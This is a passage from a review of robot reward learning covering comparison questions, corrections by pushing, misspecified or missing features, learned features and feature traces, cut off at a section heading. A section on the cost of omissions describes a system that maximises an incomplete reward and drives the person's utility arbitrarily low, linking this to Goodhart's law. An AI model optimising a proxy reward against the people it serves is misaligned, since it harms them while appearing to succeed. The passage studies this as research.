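In this experiment, the number of features mattered more than the way of choosing questions. Every method did at least 0.36 worse with 32 features than with four, while the gap between the best and worst methods was 0.05 with four features and 0.14 with 32. More features also increased computing time for information gain, which took 0.4 seconds to prepare a question about four features and over six seconds for 32. CMA-ES-IG took about 0.005 seconds.

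The simulated users had random weights on all the features, so a user with 32 features had preferences about all 32. A designer who deleted 28 of them would have sped up learning but left out most of what the user wanted. The experiment shows that complicated preferences take longer to learn, whereas the test with 64 blocks shows what happens when most of the features are irrelevant.

CMA-ES-IG may mainly benefit the person teaching the robot. Even as information gain gets closer to the right weights, it keeps showing trajectories that are mediocre by those weights, so the person sees no improvement. Dennler and colleagues asked 14 people to teach one robot to hand over objects, using four learned features, and another to express emotions, using six. On a scale from 0 to 8, participants rated the robots' adaptation to their feedback at 5.18 with CMA-ES-IG, 4.69 with CMA-ES and 4.48 with information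 gain. They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the study doesn't show which method learned them fastest.

### Asking which feature mattered

A comparison tells the robot which trajectory Ana prefers but not why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a follow-up question: which feature is most responsible for the difference? They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

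P(feature i) ∝ exp(β wᵢ |φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)|)

In the first example, Ana chooses between two paths. Their distances from the laptop differ by 1.2, and this feature has a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 0.96 to path A's advantage. Distance from the person contributes 0.24, uprightness 0.10 and height −0.08. At β = 5, the model gives a probability of 0.96 that she will name the laptop in the follow-up. Her choice of path A shows only that the four weighted differences together favour it, while her follow-up answer tells the robot which feature contributed most.

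Basu and colleagues tested this on simulated driving with seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. Naming one of seven features can add as much as 2.8 bits of information to the one bit from the comparison. With the same number of questions, the robot that asked the follow-up put more probability on the true weights and had lower regret, whether or not the simulated users made mistakes.

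They then asked ten students to answer 20 questions of each type. In ten new driving situations, the students preferred the trajectory learned with follow-up questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, the researchers were surprised to find that people's comparisons were also more consistent with their estimated rewards when the follow-up was included, with β rising from 1.6 to 5.65. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because their method picks trajectories that differ on only a few features, which makes them easier to compare.

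The comparison of methods wasn't quite even, because 20 questions with a follow-up each require 40 answers. A robot that asked 20 more comparison questions instead might have closed some of the gap. People also can't always say what drove their choice. In a simulation with one set of true weights, letting users reply "I don't know" raised the probability the robot gave to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to 0.8. When the robot also tried to anticipate these replies when choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23, and the researchers could only guess why.

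*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which of two values of a single feature they prefer. It notes that this approach is limited because someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any opinion about bounciness, colour or size in general.

Feature questions speed up learning without changing the features, so they weaken the claim that features largely determine the speed. But they only work if the person understands the features, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge. Ana can say that the laptop mattered, but she couldn't say whether the 57th output of a neural network did. Explainable features can therefore speed up learning by letting a robot ask more kinds of questions, even when they don't reduce the number of weights.

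### Starting from a better belief

A robot can also ask fewer questions if it starts with a more accurate belief about the weights. If Ana neglected the arm's distance from her in her demonstrations, the robot starts out fairly confident that this distance hardly matters, and it has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the first question. They identify neglected and irrelevant features as in their earlier work, then summarise the robot's belief as a bell curve over the weights and edit it:

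1. For features that the person demonstrated well, they keep the belief as it is.
2. For neglected features, they erase it, so that all weights are about equally plausible.
3. For irrelevant features, they concentrate it near zero.

The robot then picks questions by information gain as usual. Because it is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, it asks about those.

Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee scene and one in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated user neglected one or two of the relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief gave 13.0% better reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the user had neglected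 both the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Twelve people then answered comparison questions in the coffee scene. The robot started from either the standard or the corrected belief, and it either did or didn't tell participants which feature it was unsure about. Each participant tried all four combinations, with ten questions for each of two tasks.

| What changed | Effect on reward after ten questions | Effect on workload |
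|---|---|---|
| Corrected belief | Better: F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001 | None: p = 0.985 |
| Naming the feature | Better: F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001 | Lower: p = 0.002 |
| Both together | More than the two separate gains added up: F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002 | – |

The two changes helped about equally on their own. Naming the feature also cut the workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100 and made the questions easier to answer, but participants showed no significant preference for any of the four versions.

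These are large effects for such a small study, and they came from a robot whose features never changed. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected, so it didn't have to work this out. A simulated user gave the demonstrations, and the participants were told what to care about, so again nobody brought their own preferences. Directing attention to one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the robot can't learn how to balance a feature against the others from answers about that feature alone. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

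Part of the gain also comes from concentrating the belief near zero for the apple, the bowl, the fork and the marker, which is almost the same as deleting those four features after the designer has chosen them. When Merker and colleagues made only that correction, the robot did better than with the standard method but not as well as with the full correction. They conclude that much of the gain comes from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features, which is an alternative to choosing better features.

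### Sharing features between people

The same division between features and weights has been useful for language models. Developers often train these models on people's comparisons between pairs of responses, using one reward function for everybody. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, a model that always gives the more popular response leaves nearly half of them dissatisfied. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead use features that everyone shares and weights that belong to one person:

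R_h(response) = w_h·φ(response)

A neural network learns the features φ and weights for each person from many people's comparisons. For someone new, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, w_h. Fitting them is a logistic regression, a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably with little data.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The network learned its own features. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices, where guessing would get 50%. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt well, and with 32 or 128 learned features, further comparisons helped only slightly.

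In one test, they trained another network on the same comparisons without identifying who had made each one, then fitted personal weights to its features using the same ten examples. This did no better than not adapting at all. A network trained to predict average opinion is unlikely to learn features for the things people disagree about, and without those features, changing the weights can't capture a person's individual preferences. Because the method of adapting was similar in both cases, this is strong evidence that features can determine whether a few examples are of any use.

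But it is evidence that features should be complete, not that they should be few. Thirty comparisons provide at most 30 bits, far fewer than the 422 bits estimated earlier for 128 features. The method could still succeed because the simulated users differed in only 13 yes-or-no preferences. That makes 8,192 types of user, and identifying one takes at most 13 bits. So the amount of evidence a robot needs may depend less on how many features it has than on how much people differ, provided its features represent those differences.

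Real people may differ in more complicated ways than simulated users do. As a step towards testing this, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, each trained on the preferences of a group of real people. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases after 50 examples from a reward model that was new to it. They expect a larger advantage with individuals, because averaging over a group hides some of the disagreement between its members, but they did not test this.

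Quick adaptation also depends on a lot of earlier teaching. Barreto and colleagues trained on about 60,000 comparisons, and they prove that some error remains however many answers are collected from the same few people. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each one comes from a different randomly chosen person. Robotics researchers rarely have data from so many people. Bobu and colleagues see the same trade-off across the methods they review, where better structure makes the task easier to learn but takes effort to build.

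## What happens when the features are wrong

The language model in the last example could adapt to a new user quickly because its features already captured what users disagreed about. A designer who builds a robot arm for other people's homes can't count on that. Suppose Ana still wants the cup upright, fairly low and well away from her laptop. The robot's features could fail her in three ways:

- **Missing feature.** The robot measures the cup's height and uprightness but not its distance from the laptop, so no weights can express what Ana wants. An underspecified feature is a milder problem, since the robot has the feature and lacks only evidence about its weight.
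- **Surplus feature.** The robot also measures the distance from a bowl, which Ana doesn't care about. The right weights exist, with zero on the bowl, but the robot may not find them.
- **Feature at the wrong level.** The robot measures distance from the laptop, while Ana wants coffee kept away from all electronics. The feature works until she puts her phone on the table.

The consequences are easiest to see when a person corrects the robot by hand, because the robot changes its weights during the task.

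### Learning from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward. Engineers have traditionally treated a push on a robot arm as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its original plan.

Their robot bends its planned trajectory τ_R to fit the push, which gives a corrected trajectory τ_H. It then looks for weights that favour the corrected trajectory over the plan by as much as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights:

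maximise w·[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)] − ‖w − w_old‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the correction rule:

w_new = w_old + α[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)]

Each weight moves in proportion to the change in its feature, and α sets the step size. The robot then replans with the new weights and continues.

Ten people tested the rule on a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less pushing time than an arm that returned to its plan after each push, and it followed the desired trajectory more closely. Participants rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm, though they found it no more predictable. In each task, however, Bajcsy and colleagues had given the robot the feature that needed correcting.

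### Pushing the arm away from a laptop it cannot measure

Suppose the robot's only features are height and uprightness, and its weights on both already match Ana's preferences. It plans to pass close to the laptop. Ana pushes the arm away and, without meaning to, slightly upward. This example uses invented numbers, with α = 2.

| Feature | Planned total | Total after push | Change | Old weight | New weight |
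|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop (not measured) | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.6 | – | – |
| Height above table | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Uprightness of cup | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot has learned that Ana likes the cup high, which is the opposite of the truth. Neither of its features depends on the arm's horizontal position, so it has no reason to go round the laptop. It returns to its old route and carries the coffee past the laptop at a greater height. If Ana pushes the same way again, the weight on height will rise further.

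*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A person pushes the robot's arm away from their body, but the robot measures only the arm's distance from the table. The push happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to keep it closer to the table.

Adding the laptop feature would fix only part of the problem. The weight on laptop distance would rise by 1.2, as it should, but the weight on height would still rise by 0.4 because of Ana's accidental upward movement.

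### Updating one feature at a time

Accidental changes are common because it is hard to change only one feature of a seven-jointed arm's motion. Losey and colleagues describe a remedy that members of the group first published in 2018. They assume that the person means to change one feature at a time, so they scale the features to make them comparable and update only the weight on the one that changed most. If the robot can measure laptop distance, the push changes that feature by 0.6 and height by 0.2, so the robot does not change the weight on height.

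In simulation, a user wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards themselves by mistake. The user had to correct the robot during 3.56 timesteps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. In one task only the weight on height above the table was wrong, and in the other the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. The results were mixed:

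- With two wrong weights, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the true ones.
- With one wrong weight, it protected the cup's angle from accidental changes but did significantly worse on height, the feature that needed correcting.
- In both tasks, fewer updates moved a weight in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned.
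- The rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

None of this helps when a feature is missing. If the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, height is the feature that changed most, so the robot makes the same mistake as before. Losey and colleagues assumed that the robot had all the relevant features, and they told participants which ones it had.

Later researchers have looked for more evidence about what a person means by a push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers several pushes together, since one may make sense only in light of another. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues combine pushes with what the person says, which can clarify the features the person meant to correct.

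### How a robot can notice a missing feature

A robot can't measure a feature it lacks, but it can check how well its existing features explain a push. If Ana had wanted the cup higher, she would have pushed straight up. Most of her effort went sideways, so a preference for a higher cup explains her push poorly.

Bobu and colleagues use this idea to estimate the rationality parameter β from a single push. Let u be the person's push, and let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If d is the number of dimensions in which the robot measures a push, the estimate is

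β̂ = d / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Suppose d = 3 and Ana pushes with 6 units of force sideways and 2 upward. The upward push alone would have raised the cup just as much, so β̂ = 3 / [2(40 − 4)] = 0.04. Someone who did want a higher cup might push 2 units upward and accidentally 0.5 sideways, which gives β̂ = 3 / [2(4.25 − 4)] = 6.

To interpret these estimates, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew. They measured which values of β̂ were typical when the robot had the relevant feature and which were typical when it didn't. From this and the change in the features, the robot calculates a probability p that its features can explain the push, and it scales the update to match:

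w_new = w_old + αp[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)]

With p = 0.1, Ana's push would move the weight on height from −0.2 to −0.16 instead of to +0.2. The robot would still pass the laptop, but it would learn little that was false.

The pushes came from 12 people, who tried to change the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers ran the calculation on each push several times, removing different features from the robot's list. The estimate of β was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something false from them.

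Another 12 people then corrected a robot in four tasks. The robot had the relevant feature in only two of them. It estimated β half of the time and trusted every push the other half.

- When the feature was missing, estimating β kept the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001).
- When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no measurable harm.
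- Participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

The last result is expected, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids a mistake but doesn't learn about the laptop. To learn, it could stop and ask what the person meant or, as Bobu (2022) proposes, ask the person to teach it the missing feature.

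### When the wrong features fit too well

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the method to whole demonstrations. Their robot modelled a person's reward using three features: the efficiency of the movement, height above the table and distance from a laptop. It kept a joint belief over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people gave demonstrations in four situations.

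| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

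In the third situation, some people who steered the cup away from themselves also kept it away from the laptop. The robot could therefore explain their demonstrations very well using the laptop feature, even though it had nothing to do with their aim. Other people kept the cup away from their body but not from the laptop, and from their demonstrations the robot correctly inferred a low β. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence in the laptop explanation fell but did not disappear.

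A feature at the wrong level is hard to detect. As long as the laptop is the only device on the table, distance from the laptop equals distance from the nearest electronic device, so everything Ana does fits the laptop feature and β stays high. The error first shows when she pushes the arm away from her phone, possibly after the arm has spilled coffee on it. To find the fault earlier, a designer has to vary the objects on the table.

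The fourth situation could cause a false alarm. The robot's feature added up the cup's height at every moment, so the best trajectory dropped straight to the table and then slid along just above it. People lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them but counted as a mistake under the robot's definition. A low β can therefore also mean that the robot has the right feature but defines it differently from the person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people make choices.

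A robot can also learn a reward without a fixed list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the robot's state, so a person can teach a task the designer never expected. This removes one source of error but makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that a very flexible reward function can fit almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied examples before it can tell that none of its explanations is right.

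### How much harm an omission can do

Two theoretical results seem to disagree about the cost of leaving something out of a reward. As mentioned earlier, Abbeel and Ng showed that a small omission costs only a little performance. They write the true reward as w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features can't express. Suppose e(s) is never larger than E in either direction. The limit then follows in three steps:

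1. The robot matches the person's feature expectations, so the part of the reward that depends on features is almost the same for both.
2. At each step, the unexplained part can differ by at most 2E between the robot's behaviour and the person's.
3. Adding up these differences with discount factor γ gives a total loss of at most 2E / (1 − γ), plus the small error in matching.

With E = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2. The largest possible total at this γ is 10, so the robot loses at most 2% of it.

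The guarantee is much weaker when the missing feature is important. Ana's weight on laptop distance is 0.8. If that distance can vary from zero to one metre, the unexplained reward can differ by up to 0.8 at each moment, or by up to 16.8 over a trajectory with 21 moments and no discounting. Ana would lose the same 16.8 in the worst case, where she always keeps the cup a metre from the laptop and the robot always holds it directly over the keyboard, so the guarantee doesn't rule that case out.

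In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a world with limited resources in which a person gives a machine a reward that covers only some of the attributes the person cares about. They work out the exact conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

Suppose, for example, that a robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and care. Ana's utility is ln(speed) + ln(care), but the robot's reward is speed alone.

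| Speed | Care | Robot's reward | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.9999 | −6.91 |

The last two rows are almost identical for the robot, but Ana is much worse off in the last one. As care approaches zero, her utility falls without limit.

The example doesn't contradict Abbeel and Ng. Their guarantee doesn't apply because the part of Ana's utility that the robot ignores, ln(care), has no lower limit, so no finite E exists. Their robot also tries to match the person's features, so if Ana demonstrated a speed of 5, it would stop at 5 and leave 5 units of effort for care. The robot in the example instead maximises speed, which reduces care only because the two compete for the same effort.

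An arm that carries coffee probably falls somewhere between the two results. The harm it can do is limited to damage such as a ruined laptop. But a robot that infers weights and then maximises the reward in a new room is no longer just matching what Ana did, so it loses the protection of matching. The pessimistic result is more relevant to systems that optimise harder and control more resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* connects such failures to research on Goodhart's law, which studies how optimising a stand-in for a goal can lead away from the goal.

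Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the objective over time. Pushing the robot is one way to update it, but this works only if the robot can represent what the person is trying to correct. Otherwise, when Ana pushes the robot to protect her laptop, it may just change the weight it puts on height.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

A designer may also give the robot a feature but set its weight without having seen a situation where that feature matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem, using the example of a robot that meets terrain unseen in training. As Bobu and colleagues summarise the method, the robot treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants, without assuming that the reward is right everywhere. It assumes that the reward led to nearly optimal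 behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer tests a coffee robot only in rooms without a stove and leaves the weight on stove distance at zero. The robot considers two hypotheses: the designer doesn't care about stoves, or staying away from them matters. Both fit the tests equally well, so the robot keeps its initial belief of 0.5 in each. In Ana's kitchen, it can take a short route past the stove, worth 3.0 if stoves don't matter and 1.0 if they do, or a detour worth 2.8 either way. It would choose the short route if it took the designer's zero literally. If it averages over the two hypotheses instead, it values the short route at 2.0 and takes the detour.

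The result depends on the robot's initial assumptions about what the designer wants. Suppose it also treated as equally likely the hypothesis that the designer wants cups close to the stove, under which the short route is worth 5.0. The short route's average value over the three hypotheses would then be 3.0, and the robot would take it. It would choose the detour only if it also gave extra weight to bad outcomes.

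Like other methods that track uncertainty about weights, this one can represent uncertainty about the weight on stove distance only if stove distance is one of the robot's features. Bobu and colleagues note that such methods still assume that one of the robot's hypotheses matches what the person wants.

### Features that don't matter

To avoid missing features, a designer might include everything the robot can measure. As with the apple earlier, the robot may then attribute the laptop's importance to an extra feature. Tien and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

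Suppose a bowl stands beside the laptop, and the cup's distances from the laptop and the bowl both start with a weight of zero. Ana's push moves the cup 0.6 further from the laptop and 0.5 further from the bowl. With α = 2, the correction rule gives laptop distance a weight of 1.2 and bowl distance 1.0. These weights work as long as the bowl stays beside the laptop.

Then someone moves the bowl to the other side of the table. One route has a total distance of 1.5 from the laptop and 0.5 from the bowl, so the robot values it at 1.80 + 0.50 = 2.30. Another has totals of 0.8 and 1.6, which gives 0.96 + 1.60 = 2.56. The robot chooses the second route, carrying the coffee closer to the laptop to protect a bowl nobody cares about. Updating one feature at a time would have prevented this, but only narrowly. If the push had increased the cup's distance from the bowl slightly more than its distance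 from the laptop, the robot would have learned only about the bowl.

More recent evidence suggests that leaving out a relevant feature is usually worse than including an irrelevant one. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people who compare the effects of different settings on an assistive robot. Removing some of the outcomes that mattered to these users sharply increased the errors in predicting their preferences, while adding irrelevant outcomes increased the errors only modestly. Park and Collins advise designers to keep any feature that is moderately likely to matter, but not to add measurements without a good reason.

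However, with eight outcomes, even the best way of choosing questions needed about 413 comparisons from simulated users to reduce the error to 10%. Someone teaching a robot at home might answer only ten or twenty, which gives the robot much less evidence that the bowl doesn't matter.

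## Features chosen by engineers, learned from data and taught by people

If leaving out a feature usually does more harm than including an unnecessary one, designers need a way to find out what a robot's users care about. They can rely on their own intuition, extract features from recordings of the robot's behaviour, or have people teach the features. Relying on intuition requires no effort from users, but designers may overlook features that users disagree about. Users can teach the robot those features, but this takes time they would rather use to get the robot to do its job.

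### Four features for driving

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of simulated drives and asked which they preferred. Their program chose each pair to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) report in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that the participants' learned rewards were similar, and that the best trajectories under those rewards were almost indistinguishable. Either these people wanted much the same thing from a car, or the features could not express how their preferences differed.

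Katz and colleagues used the same simulator and four hand-coded features. In the table, v is the car's speed, θ its heading, x its position across the road and y its position along the road. The other car is at x′ and y′.

| Feature | How the program computes it | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | From the distance to the nearest lane centre | In the middle of a lane |
| Keeping speed | −(v − 1)² | At the maximum speed, 1 |
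| Heading | sin θ | Pointing straight along the road |
| Avoiding collisions | −exp(−[7(x − x′)² + 3(y − y′)²]) | Far from the other car |

These formulas limit which preferences the weights can represent. The collision feature squares the distance along the road, so a car in the same lane position as the other car gets −0.47 whether it is 0.5 ahead or 0.5 behind. One driver may like to get in front while another prefers to stay behind, but no weight on this feature can represent that difference. Because the designer has included a feature for the other car, they could easily believe that it covers everything people care about regarding that car.

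Hand-coded features can still show differences between people. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), users answered 150 questions about driving with four similar features, and their weights fell into two groups. Two users seemed to value avoiding collisions slightly differently, which can correspond to more aggressive driving. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) repeats this result. On a second task, tossing an object, the same approach sorted users into four groups. In another driving study, Bıyık found that people varied widely in how much they cared about lane centres and road boundaries, but hardly at all in how much they cared about speed and collisions. So some of the similarity probably comes from the task, since most people want to get somewhere without crashing.

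### One learned feature for each driver

Katz and colleagues added a fifth feature to capture what the four features missed. A small neural network computes it from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The reward is still a weighted sum, but training adjusts the fifth feature as well as the weights to make the person's past choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

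Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions that the program chose for them and 75 standard ones. For each driver, the researchers trained 40 networks on the first 70 answers, kept the five that best predicted the next 30, and tested those five on the standard questions. Adding the fifth feature to the hand-coded ones improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except user 3, whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. The best trajectories varied between drivers when the fifth feature was included, but with the hand-coded features alone they were nearly identical for everyone except user 13, who had often chosen drives in reverse.

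The extra feature may reveal each driver's individual style, but a network with about 600 adjustable numbers can also fit chance patterns in 70 answers. The accuracy results are good evidence against pure overfitting, because memorised answers don't help on new questions. The smallest gains amount to only one or two of the 75 questions. But if the feature were equally likely to help or hurt each driver, at least 14 of 15 drivers would improve in only about one study in 2,000.

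Even a real improvement in prediction may not come from capturing each driver's personal style. The hand-coded heading feature gives 1 for driving forwards, 0 for facing sideways and −1 for facing backwards, so it scores sideways halfway between the other two. The network for user 1 learned a feature with a sharp peak at straight ahead and low values everywhere else, which might predict almost anybody's choices better. Most of the learned features also reflected speed, heading and collision avoidance to some degree, so the gains may partly have come from correcting the engineers' formulas. Predicting each driver's answers with a feature learned from somebody else would test this. If borrowed features worked just as well, the gains would be little evidence of personal style. Katz and colleagues left the related idea of a single feature for all users to future work.

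The varied trajectories are weaker evidence than the accuracy. Networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points can also disagree, and choosing the best of 10,000 trajectories, as the researchers did, favours any that a network overrates. The differences between drivers would be stronger evidence if they were clearly larger than the differences between one driver's five networks. User 3's result shows the risk of relying on the trajectories. This driver's learned feature didn't improve accuracy, and the resulting trajectory was the only one that Katz and colleagues did not count as safe.

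The engineers' choices also limited what the network could learn. It received only the distance between the cars, so, like the hand-coded feature, it could not distinguish being in front from being behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input showing whether the gap was growing or shrinking, user 1's feature came to favour being in front. The input did not have this effect for every driver, which is weak evidence that the learned features reflect differences between drivers.

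### Learning from raw states

A designer can also drop the hand-coded features altogether. Deep inverse reinforcement learning feeds the raw state into a neural network that outputs the reward. For the robot arm in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the raw state was 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and nearby objects. The network's inner layers compute intermediate numbers that serve as features, although nobody has named them. Training follows the maximum-entropy method. It raises the reward of the person's demonstrations and lowers the reward of sampled trajectories that score well under the current network. The direction of each adjustment is

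slope = average of ∇R(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇R(τ) over the samples

where ∇R(τ) lists how much the reward of τ would change with a small change in each of the network's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum, ∇R(τ) is just φ(τ), and this reduces to the earlier formula with β = 1.

The robot now has to work out both what matters and how much it matters from the same few demonstrations. If Ana shows the arm a path around her laptop, a robot with a flexible network could infer that she wants the arm to stay away from the laptop, keep the cup upright or follow curved paths in general. All three explanations fit her demonstration, and as with single pushes, only many varied examples can rule out the wrong ones.

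### Features that reconstruct a motion

Robots can record plenty of their own behaviour without help, so another option is to learn the features from those recordings first, then use the person's answers only to learn the weights. An autoencoder learns features with two neural networks. An encoder compresses a behaviour into a short list of numbers, and a decoder produces an approximate copy of the behaviour from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, and the numbers in the list are then used as the features. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the features close to a standard bell curve, so that their scales don't differ wildly.

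This training preserves whatever helps rebuild the motion, which may not be what people notice. Dennler and colleagues give the example of gestures that express fear and excitement. The robot's joints are in very similar positions in both, but people interpret the two gestures very differently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fearful gesture and an excited one differ by 4 degrees at one joint. If an autoencoder gives both the same features, its decoder can reconstruct the midpoint and be wrong by only 2 degrees for each, a squared error of 4. Merging two head turns that differ by 40 degrees would produce a squared error of 400. An autoencoder with few features will therefore use them to distinguish the head turns, even if people care very much whether the robot looks frightened and not at all how far its head turns. No choice of reward weights can then distinguish the fearful gesture from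 the excited one, because their features are the same.

The pattern was similar for images. Dennler and colleagues took images that people had chosen for a robot's screen and looked up their nearest matches. One person had chosen a map to show that the robot was searching. The autoencoders matched it to images with a similar square composition, while features trained on people's choices matched it to other map-like images.

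### Teaching one feature at a time

If neither engineers nor recordings reliably supply the right features, the robot can ask the person. A low estimate of β can tell a robot that it lacks a feature, but not which one. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed that the robot should then request a new kind of input, which they call a feature trace. In the coffee example, it works as follows:

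1. Ana pushes the arm away from her laptop, and the robot finds that its features explain the push poorly.
2. She holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. This is one trace. She gives several more in different directions and from different heights.
3. The robot trains a neural network to compute a feature that starts high and falls steadily along every trace.
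4. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses Ana's original push to update the weight.

The feature here measures closeness to the laptop, so Ana's weight on it should become negative. She only has to move the arm so that the feature keeps decreasing. She doesn't have to assign a number to any position, which people do unreliably.

The training signal is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a feature in place of a reward:

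P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 journal version, provides 465 ordered pairs. Training also pushes the starts of all traces towards one shared value and the ends towards another, so the probability above should be 0.5 for any two starts or any two ends. Ten traces therefore give the robot 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones. These pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 4,740 separate answers would, but Ana only has to move the arm ten times to provide them.

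Bobu and colleagues first provided the traces themselves, using a real seven-jointed arm. Four traces were enough for the robot to learn height above the table or closeness to a laptop well. It learned only the rough shape of a harder feature, which penalised moving above either of two objects or between them. In tasks where the robot had two features and lacked a third, the researchers then compared learning from up to ten traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning from up to ten full demonstrations. The demonstrations contained more states and the researchers had chosen them to be informative, but the traces led to a more accurate reward whatever the amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001).

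Twelve people new to the method then gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse, which some found frustrating. The features learned from their traces were still far closer to the experts' features than to random ones. When the robot lacked just one feature, learning it from a novice's traces led to a better reward function than deep inverse reinforcement learning produced from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

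*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extended the method to a robot that starts with no features. With traces from experts, teaching the features separately worked better than learning everything from demonstrations once the reward depended on two or three features. With traces from novices, it had no reliable advantage. The comparison was unfavourable to the novices because their simulated traces were compared with expert demonstrations on a real arm. But the result also suggests that small errors in each feature add up when the whole reward depends on taught features, so the method seems better suited to adding missing features than to building a complete set.

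Engineers were also still involved. The networks learned poorly when given both positions and orientations, because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers gave each network only the kind its feature needed. They also told participants which feature to teach. At home, Ana would have to work out what had bothered her about the motion. That is easy when the feature concerns a laptop, but as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, somebody who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know how to demonstrate decreasing comfort.

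### Asking which motions are alike

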